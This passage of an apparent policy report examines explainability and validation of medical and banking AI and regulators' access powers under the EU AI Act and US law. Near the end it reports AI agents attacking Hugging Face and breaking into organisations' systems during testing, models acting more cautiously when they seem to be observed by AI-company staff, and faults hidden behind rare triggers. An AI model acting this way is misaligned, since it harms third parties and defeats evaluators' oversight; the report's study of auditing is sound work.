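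A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model but not why, so a doctor is likely to fill in the reason she would have used herself. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and the heat map highlights the lower left lung as the most influential area. The doctor may assume that the model detected fluid there, but the heat map would look the same if the model had responded to the edge of the heart or to a flaw in the image.

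The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* reports that the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi shares this concern. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* adds that, according to her research, people trust explainable AI more even when it is less accurate.

Different explanation methods can also give a doctor opposite impressions. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5% probability of diabetes. SHAP showed the patient's age raising that probability, while the paper's own method showed age lowering it. The paper's method estimates how much someone should change their guess about the output after learning that the patient is 30, whereas SHAP measures something else. A doctor who sees a coloured bar labelled "age" is unlikely to know which of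 the two it shows.

Babic and colleagues would put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, because trials show how a product performs in the hands of its intended users. They would also give users limited black-box access by letting them ask for results with different inputs. For example, doctors and expectant parents can use a decision aid together to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitating a very premature baby.

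They make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource. When predictions of kidney damage determine which patients get dialysis, they would choose a readable model even if it were less accurate, because patients should be able to see that the procedure is fair. A loan refusal is closer to this case than to a diagnosis, and it uses the kind of structured data on which Rudin found that readable models do well. The medical argument against explanations therefore gives a bank little support for using an opaque credit model.

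### The comparison with drugs

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. Babic and colleagues think doctors could treat medical AI similarly. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and other experts have examined it.

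Most AI devices have not been through trials comparable to those for drugs, which weakens this comparison. Babic and colleagues themselves report that most had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The drug comparison is a good argument for running trials on AI, but it doesn't justify trusting a product that has had none.

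Drug trials measure whether patients get better, but tests of AI devices often measure only whether the output matches a diagnosis. A device can pass such a test without helping patients, for example if its warnings are accurate but nobody acts on them.

Results also transfer less easily from one hospital to another for a model than for a drug, because a model's performance depends on local patients, equipment and record-keeping. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. In a general practice where 20 of 1,000 have it, the model raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 16% are right.

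A model's detection rate can also fall. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested a sepsis warning model that the software company Epic had supplied to hundreds of hospitals. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 on their own patients, and the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. They found this by comparing its warnings with patient outcomes. Explanations of individual warnings would not have revealed the miss rate.

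Companies can also update software after approval, whereas changing a drug's active ingredient would make it a new drug. A trial of last year's model may therefore provide little evidence about how this year's performs.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

The best argument for giving a doctor an explanation is that validation shows how often a model is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about her patient. Scientific American's *The Question Medical AI Can’t Answer* calls the reason for a decision "crucial information", and Rawal and colleagues think that understanding a model's decisions can help users find and correct its errors. Suppose a model reports a collapsed lung, and the heat map highlights a tube already inserted to treat it. The radiologist would have good reason to suspect that the model had detected the treatment instead of the condition.

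Experiments give this argument modest support. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* study, 76 dermatologists used AI to help diagnose images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher when the system explained its diagnoses in dermatological terms than when it gave only a diagnosis.

In a less encouraging experiment, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, 457 clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed the cause. Each clinician saw predictions from a reasonably good model in some cases, and in others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps with the predictions.

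| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 64.0% |

The biased model's heat maps often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the fault. Yet clinicians were only 2.3 points more accurate with the heat maps than without them, which could easily be due to chance. The heat maps did little to protect clinicians against a bad model, though they didn't make them less accurate, as Ghassemi had feared they would.

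The two experiments involved different diseases and tasks, so they can't show whether explanations in medical language work better than heat maps. But they suggest that a regulator should treat an explanation as a product feature and ask for evidence that it improves decisions. This fits Babic and colleagues' own standard. If doctors diagnose more accurately with an explanation than without it, a trial with the intended users will show the benefit.

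### What the FDA asks for

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the model and its data, keep test data separate from training data, and report performance with confidence intervals. It also asks them to explain how people will use the device and, where appropriate, to test how well people use it. The recommendations are not binding, but a maker that ignores them still has to convince the FDA that its device is safe and effective.

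The FDA also asks for results by subgroup, such as age, sex and race, because an overall average can hide poor results in one group. Suppose a skin cancer model detects 92% of cancers in 900 patients with light skin and 70% in 100 patients with dark skin. The overall figure is 89.8%, close to the result for light skin. The margin of error for the smaller group is about 9 points, so the maker would need more patients to measure the gap well, but the problem is already clear.

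The label should state what the device is for, what data it needs, how it performed and where it is known to fail. The draft includes an example model card for this purpose. It does not generally require a post-hoc explanation of every output for approval.

Congress created the predetermined change control plan in 2022 to handle updates, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, a maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might plan to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners and release the new version only if the model still detects at least 90% of cases in a fixed test. This deals with part of the updating problem, though the FDA has to trust the maker to follow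 the plan.

A company can sometimes avoid FDA review by letting doctors see the basis for its software's advice. Under a 2016 law, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exemption makes sense for a program that applies a published guideline and cites it. But if the "basis" is only a post-hoc approximation of an opaque model, a false sense of understanding would replace the review that might have caught the model's errors.

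### The European Medicines Agency's position

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends SHAP and LIME, but only in a limited role. Its 2024 reflection paper covers AI used to develop, make and monitor medicines, such as a model that helps select patients for a trial. The paper does not set rules for diagnostic devices, which the EMA generally does not approve.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) prefers transparent models. It may accept an opaque one if the developer shows that transparent models perform poorly or are not robust enough. The developer should then provide details of the model's design, training and test results, and a plan for managing the risks. The EMA recommends explanation methods where possible to support review and monitoring, and names SHAP and LIME as examples. These explanations supplement the performance evidence but can't replace it. The faults of these methods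 still matter, because a company seeking approval has an interest in which explanation it submits.

### How American banks validate a model

From 2011, the main American guidance on bank models was a letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps much of the basic approach and divides validation into three components.

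Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data. A validator at the bank in the loan example would ask why the model deducts 6 points for a missed payment and whether the evidence supports that figure. Such questions are harder to answer if the bank uses a neural network. The agencies suggest that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical in some cases. The validator could run SHAP or compare the network with a simple scorecard. If the scorecard predicted defaults equally well, the bank would have trouble justifying the network.

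Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank's model predicted that 4% of 1,000 borrowers in one score band would default, and 62 did. If the prediction was right and the defaults were independent, the bank should expect about 40 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 6.2. The actual number is about 3.5 standard deviations above that, so the model probably underestimates the risk. The evidence would be weaker if a recession had caused many of the defaults, because they would not be independent.

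Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may adjust or rebuild it.

Banks do most of the work of assessing their models themselves. The agencies call for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. These experts resemble Cen and Alur's internal auditors. Banks also commonly keep an inventory of their models and document what validators recommended and how the developers responded. Government examiners can then check these records.

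The American agencies expect a bank that buys a model to learn about its design and data and to analyse its results, even if the bank does not get the code or training data. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to use the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates holds that a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. The Emirati rule would exclude a lot of AI. In the UK survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents said that they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models.

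### Lighter guidance for banks, and a gap for newer AI

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew related material, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its handbook booklet on model risk (OCC, 2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say the 2021 booklet called for a judgement about whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its intended use. The 2026 guidance includes nothing as direct, so American supervisors now put less emphasis on explainability than they did five years ago.

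The April guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC still lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI, in a report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

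In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, which the OCC now calls "Super Intelligence". It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, because the April guidance covers other models. Examiners can consider what a system may do, who oversees it, and how the bank tests it and would recover from a failure. The framework rates risk more by the consequences of a failure than by technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of several factors in rating a system's risk, and notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

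### Letting banks use models they can't fully explain

*Managing explanations* comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, though its views are the authors' own. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list familiar faults of SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. These explanations can be inaccurate, unstable, or plausible but misleading, may not hold for a wider population, and have no agreed correct answer to be checked against. The paper still suggests that banks use several methods together, because a customer, a senior manager and a supervisor need different things.

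They also note that existing rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors expect more scrutiny of riskier models, and opacity tends to raise a model's risk rating.

Their first remedy is to make developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one across a range of conditions. If it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" but falls slightly short on explainability, a supervisor could grant a waiver. In return, the bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests (some by outsiders), monitoring, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

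They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because the bank gains if its model underestimates risk. They suggest allowing opaque models only for certain types of exposure, or setting a stricter output floor. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the standard formulas give £100 billion and the bank's own models give £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. A floor of 85%, for example, would raise this to £85 billion. Unlike an explanation, the floor limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody understands the fault.

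The waiver makes sense where a bank quickly learns whether its model was right, as it often does with card fraud. It is riskier for long loans. A model may look excellent for five years because there was no recession, and the supervisor would then have granted the waiver without evidence of how the model performs in one.

Google, which sells AI services to banks, argues in a white paper that extensive outcome testing should be the primary evidence that a model is sound. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors is more cautious. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it suggests insurers could deploy complex models only alongside tools such as SHAP or LIME, and should consider simpler models if the risk is high or the tools are inadequate.

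### How the two sectors compare

| | AI medical devices under the FDA | Bank models under US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Accuracy overall and by subgroup, and sometimes use by clinicians | Design, predictions against outcomes, and performance over time |
| Who tests | The maker, with FDA review of the results | The bank or its contractors, with later supervision |
| When the regulator looks | Usually before sale, and again after major changes outside an approved plan | Mostly during examinations, after the model is in use |
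| What records exist | The application, test results, label and any change plan | The model inventory, validation reports and monitoring results |
| Role of explanations | Supplementary, though a reviewable basis can exempt some software | Supplementary, as one way to assess a model's design |

Neither regulator routinely runs its own tests of the product, so both depend on evidence from a company with an interest in the result. The FDA's advantage is that it can keep most devices off the market until it is satisfied. A bank supervisor sees the same institution repeatedly and can compare its predictions with the losses that follow.

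The two sectors also differ in whom the testing protects. A medical validation study counts missed diagnoses and false alarms, both of which harm patients. The banking agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are losses, reporting errors and poor decisions by the bank. A model that rejects reliable borrowers costs the bank profit, but it might still pass all of the bank's checks.

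Outcomes analysis is particularly bad at finding that mistake. Doctors studying a cancer test can follow up the patients whom the model classified as healthy and count the cancers it missed, but the bank never learns whether the applicant it refused at 48 points would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of people below the cut-off and see how many default, but that costs money. A comparison of similar applicants, as in the Apple Card inquiry, can reveal unequal treatment, but not whether the bank was wrong to refuse credit.

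## What access can regulators get, and can it be given safely?

EU law now gives regulators stronger powers over the largest general-purpose models than over a bank's loan model. The European Commission can order a company like OpenAI or Anthropic to give it access to a model's weights. In early December 2026, however, it said it had sent those two companies only requests for information. A national authority examining a loan model can get documents and training data, but must show that these are not enough before it can see source code. In the United States, three states are preparing for audits by outsiders, and a federal agency has demanded documents and testimony from AI developers.

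### Powers over a loan model in the EU

Market-surveillance authorities check whether products comply with EU law. For a bank's loan model, the authority will normally be the one that already supervises the bank. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data it needs for its work.

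The authority can get source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already exhausted the tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. If the bank used a neural network, the code might be a few hundred lines that load a file of weights, and would reveal little by itself. The authority may have other options, because the EU's general law on product inspections also allows it to demand access to embedded software, visit without warning and buy products under a cover identity.

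A notified body must approve some high-risk systems before they are sold. Notified bodies are organisations that member states have designated to certify products, and the provider chooses which one to use. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body can examine the data sets, visit the provider's premises and demand more tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. The provider must also report any planned change that could affect compliance. These checks won't help the loan applicant, because the Act lets providers of credit models certify themselves.

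Inspecting the model itself last makes sense for many questions about fairness, because queries are nearly enough to answer them. It works less well for a concealed fault, because a model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger would pass the earlier tests. An examiner with only clean results will then struggle to argue that those tests were insufficient.

No authority can have used these powers on a credit model yet, because the high-risk rules for such models do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the data protection authority has better powers under Article 58 of the GDPR. It can order the bank to provide any information the authority needs and get access to the bank's premises and computers.

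### Powers over general-purpose models

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act if the information the Office has formally requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, for instance after a warning from its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026.

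The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, is much more specific. The European Commission may demand the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may also demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Providers must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make them switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

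The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission has to specify what it wants and by when. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It doesn't have to open formal proceedings first, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market based on preliminary evidence.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

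The most closely watched requests concern two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. If the AI Office also finds the answers to its formal requests insufficient, it will have grounds to examine the models.

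On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No public report describes the Commission using its power to examine a model.

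The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they use only in-house is exempt. If the exemption covers internal models, an examiner could not get access to the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is enough.

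### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The auditor can see the company's data, enter its premises and question its staff. The company must publish the report and respond to the recommendations. The auditor cannot have done other work for the company on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row.

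The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that worries critics of audit washing. The Commission can also investigate by itself. In January 2025, it asked the social network X for internal documents about its recommendation system and for access to some of its programming interfaces. The AI Act does not require a similar yearly audit of general-purpose models, so the AI Office has to decide which models to examine and find people to examine them.

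### State audit laws and federal demands in the United States

In 2026, three states passed laws on auditing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on the legislation. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. California is setting standards for auditors and creating a state register, and only auditors on the register may offer or conduct AI audits. Virginia has told a commission to study how the state could license auditors. Developers in Illinois may therefore have to hire auditors before there is much agreement about what a good audit involves.

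A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced models to give the Department of Energy the models' code, training data and weights on request.

Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its older consumer-protection powers. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Each demand is over 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a blog summary of that article. Curi (2026) also reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

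These demands can help an investigator judge whether a company took due care. She can compare what it told customers about safety with what its staff knew, and question executives under oath, without needing the model's weights. But the reported demands would not show her whether the model has a fault that the company has missed.

### What companies grant voluntarily

Most outside testing of frontier models still depends on the developer's consent. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but doesn't specify what access each involves. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed an access level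 (AL) for each.

| Level and matching term in the code | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters, and the model's written reasoning | Instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, how well its safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
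| AL2, "the state of the art" | The same, plus output probabilities, responses of the safety filters, and further training on the evaluator's data | The same, plus detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | The same, plus full access to activations, gradients and safety filters | The same, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the evaluators' results |

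The match with the code is the paper's own interpretation, and its list of current practices comes from public documents. At that time, external evaluators mostly had black-box access, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had a week or less, while the code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Some evaluators therefore received less than even the lowest level of access.

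OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further in other respects, giving British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. But as far as public documents showed, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. The Commission now has the formal power to demand everything in AL3 and more.

More access of one kind doesn't always make up for less of another. An evaluator with a week may not have time to read full internal test reports, let alone act on them. Access to output probabilities can save some time, because they show how likely an answer is, which she would otherwise have to estimate by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

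### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Companies worry that evaluators will learn how their models work, and even grey-box access can reveal some of this. A language model computes the scores for all possible next words from one list of internal numbers. If the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 words, the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An evaluator who collects the full scores for 5,000 different texts and counts the independent patterns among them learns the length of the list, a basic measure of the model's size that many companies keep secret.

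This is far from enough to copy the model, and the usual safeguards are legal. Experts who work for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. A contract can impose the same duties on a private evaluator. It is harder to stop an evaluator who works for several developers from carrying ideas between them, which can happen without copying any files.

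Theft of the weights would be much worse, because the thief could run the model and remove its safeguards. De facto white-box access avoids creating this risk, because the examiner works through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Even if the examiner could get the interface to output the weights, copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 1,000 days if the interface returned at most one gigabyte a day.

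For more sensitive work, the provider can offer a room on its premises with dedicated computers, no wireless connections and screened visitors. It can also issue accounts that expire and give each evaluator only the access their task requires. According to the paper, other industries routinely use such measures. These measures also limit the risk that a dishonest evaluator might use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

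Security and a fair test can still conflict. The provider wants to log everything the evaluators do in case one of them steals something, but it would also see the test questions in the logs and could train the model on them. The Commission can have logging switched off to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A less drastic solution would be for a third party to keep the logs sealed and open them only if there were signs of a leak.

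### Personal data

Training data can contain people's debts, illnesses and private messages. Rotterdam gave this as its reason for refusing to release its data to journalists. A regulator has legal powers and duties that a journalist lacks, but it often doesn't need to hold the records. The provider can keep them and answer questions about them, such as how many self-employed borrowers the bank's model was trained on.

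Answers about groups can still expose individuals. If an examiner learns that 500 borrowers earn £40,000 on average, and that the average is £39,900 without one of them, the examiner can work out that the missing person earns £89,900 (£20,000,000 minus £19,910,100). The interface therefore has to block such pairs of questions or add a little random noise to each answer. Noise hardly affects an average over thousands of people but can hide a real difference in a small group, such as the 52 young people in Rotterdam's data. For small groups, the examiner may need to see the records in a secure room.

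### Cost and scarce expertise

Company staff have to prepare documents, supervise visitors and answer questions, and a long evaluation may delay a release. The paper suggests that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard terms so that they needn't negotiate every time. It also argues that the benefits may outweigh the burden, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. Their volunteering is weak evidence for deeper access, because they have mostly chosen cheaper, less intrusive assessments.

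Regulators may find it harder to recruit people than to get access. In the months before the new powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none.

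Strict rules on independence make the shortage worse. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, and any staff or resources the two share. Many people who know how to examine a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them or relied on free access from one. The rule doesn't disqualify everyone with such ties, which seems sensible because the alternative may be an independent examiner who can't recognise a misleading answer.

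### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

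This would give evaluators the access to people that Chiodo considers essential, but he fears that evaluators would befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the plan was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the company's right to redact. Important findings about a model's safeguards will often be security-sensitive, so the company would have a legitimate reason to remove the evidence readers need.

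Bank supervision shows that these concerns are realistic. American supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its staff were often too deferential. Supervisors can reduce this danger by moving examiners between banks every few years. An AI evaluator would also be more independent if a public body chose and paid her and decided what she had to redact. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed something closer to this, with EU safety teams inside frontier companies.

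Martino Lena considers access necessary but insufficient, because providers still decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these decisions, so that the AI Office can see what each provider chose without dictating the choice. An evaluator embedded at a provider could then compare the provider's stated reason for ending a test with what the evaluator had heard there.

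### Is the audited model the one in the product?

This access is of little use if the provider shows the examiner one model and uses another. She can start by recording a cryptographic hash of the file she tests. The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code. If the bank changes even one weight, the hash changes.

She then has to get the fingerprint of the model that serves customers. If the bank computes it, the bank could fingerprint the approved file again instead of the model in use. Some processors can help because they contain an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can sign a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, using a key from the manufacturer. An enclave can also run an examiner's confidential test on a provider's confidential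 model without showing either party the other's material. But the examiner has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken the security of several generations of enclaves.

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the hardware with mathematics. The provider first publishes the fingerprint c = H(w), where w stands for the weights and H for the hash function. When the examiner sends an input x, the provider returns the output y with a proof that it knows weights w for which

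H(w) = c and f(x, w) = y,

where f is the computation the model performs. The examiner can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. A bank could no longer answer from a different model or secretly swap the application, as in Goyal and colleagues' simulation. But proving an answer takes far more computation than producing it, and the paper expects that such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. The proof would also cover only the examiner's queries, unless the bank attached one to every customer's result.

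For an ordinary loan model, a simpler check may work better. The examiner keeps a copy of the approved model, collects real applications with the scores the bank gave them, and runs them through her copy. The bank's formula always gives the same score for the same application, so any mismatch needs an explanation. If the model in use gave a different score in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 applications would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one mismatch. If it differed in one case in 100,000, the chance would be about 0.3%. The examiner should get some of the records from applicants, because the bank could falsify its own.

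Language models are harder to match because they often choose words at random. The same model can answer the same question differently, so the examiner has to compare how often each answer appears. An honest provider may also save money by running a compressed version, which has a different fingerprint and behaves slightly differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that a model can change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the version the company releases.

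A matching fingerprint shows only that the files used to make it are unchanged. The bank could keep the approved model but raise its cut-off from 60 to 70, or a provider could rewrite its chatbot's instructions, and the model's fingerprint would still match. The examiner can include the instructions, filters and settings in the fingerprint, but not a loan officer's habits or the websites an agent will read next week.

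Even when examiners get the same product as customers, it may treat them differently. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapted their behaviour to who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Chiodo would therefore sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help examiners anticipate new problems. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but he says that this is no longer visible in newer models and that researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem.

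## What does an affected person need that an audit cannot give?

An examiner with full access might find that the bank's loan model is accurate and treats groups lawfully, but the applicant's score of 48 could still be wrong. If the two missed payments on her file belong to someone with a similar name, she should have scored 60, and the bank should have lent to her. The examiner is unlikely to notice the error, because the examiner works from the same records as the bank. The applicant could spot it immediately if somebody told her that missed payments had counted against her.

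### What people can do with reasons

Wachter and colleagues argue that explanations can help people use their GDPR right to correct inaccurate data. In 2017 they found nothing in the GDPR that obliged a company to say which data had most influenced a decision. If a company holds tens of thousands of items about someone, she might have to check them all. With a counterfactual that mentions her income, she knows where to start, and the company need not reveal how its model works. They propose giving counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even where a human took part.

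This helps only if the counterfactual mentions the faulty entry. If the letter mentioned only income, the applicant would check her income, find it correct and never learn about the missed payments. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data. For a model with three inputs, the bank could send her the three recorded values instead.

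In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases a moral right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules that powerful institutions apply to them, plan their lives around those rules, and hold someone to account for mistakes. She thinks institutions that people cannot realistically avoid are fair and legitimate only if they allow this. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers, and the teachers the city fired could not find anyone to explain why. Evidence that the model was right on average would not have addressed a teacher's objection that it was wrong about her.

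Vredenburgh also considers whether published audit results would be enough. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. To dispute the use of a test, applicants need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant to the job.

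### What Alice was not told

Hinns and colleagues invent a lender, Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. He refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted. Bob could also have told her that the model would have accepted her the first time if she had identified as male. He had said he preferred explanations that change the fewest factors, and this one changes only one, but he withholds it to avoid revealing that gender mattered.

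Critics can reply to Wachter and colleagues that a false or selected explanation does not help anyone understand, contest or change a decision. Vredenburgh agrees about false explanations, which she calls useless or harmful. The explanation Alice was given was true, and following it got her a loan. But it misled her about the decision and hid her best ground for appeal, so she waited two years for a loan that a man with the same income and experience would have got at once.

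What Alice or an examiner could discover depends on their access.

| Who is looking | What she could discover | What she might still not know |
|---|---|---|
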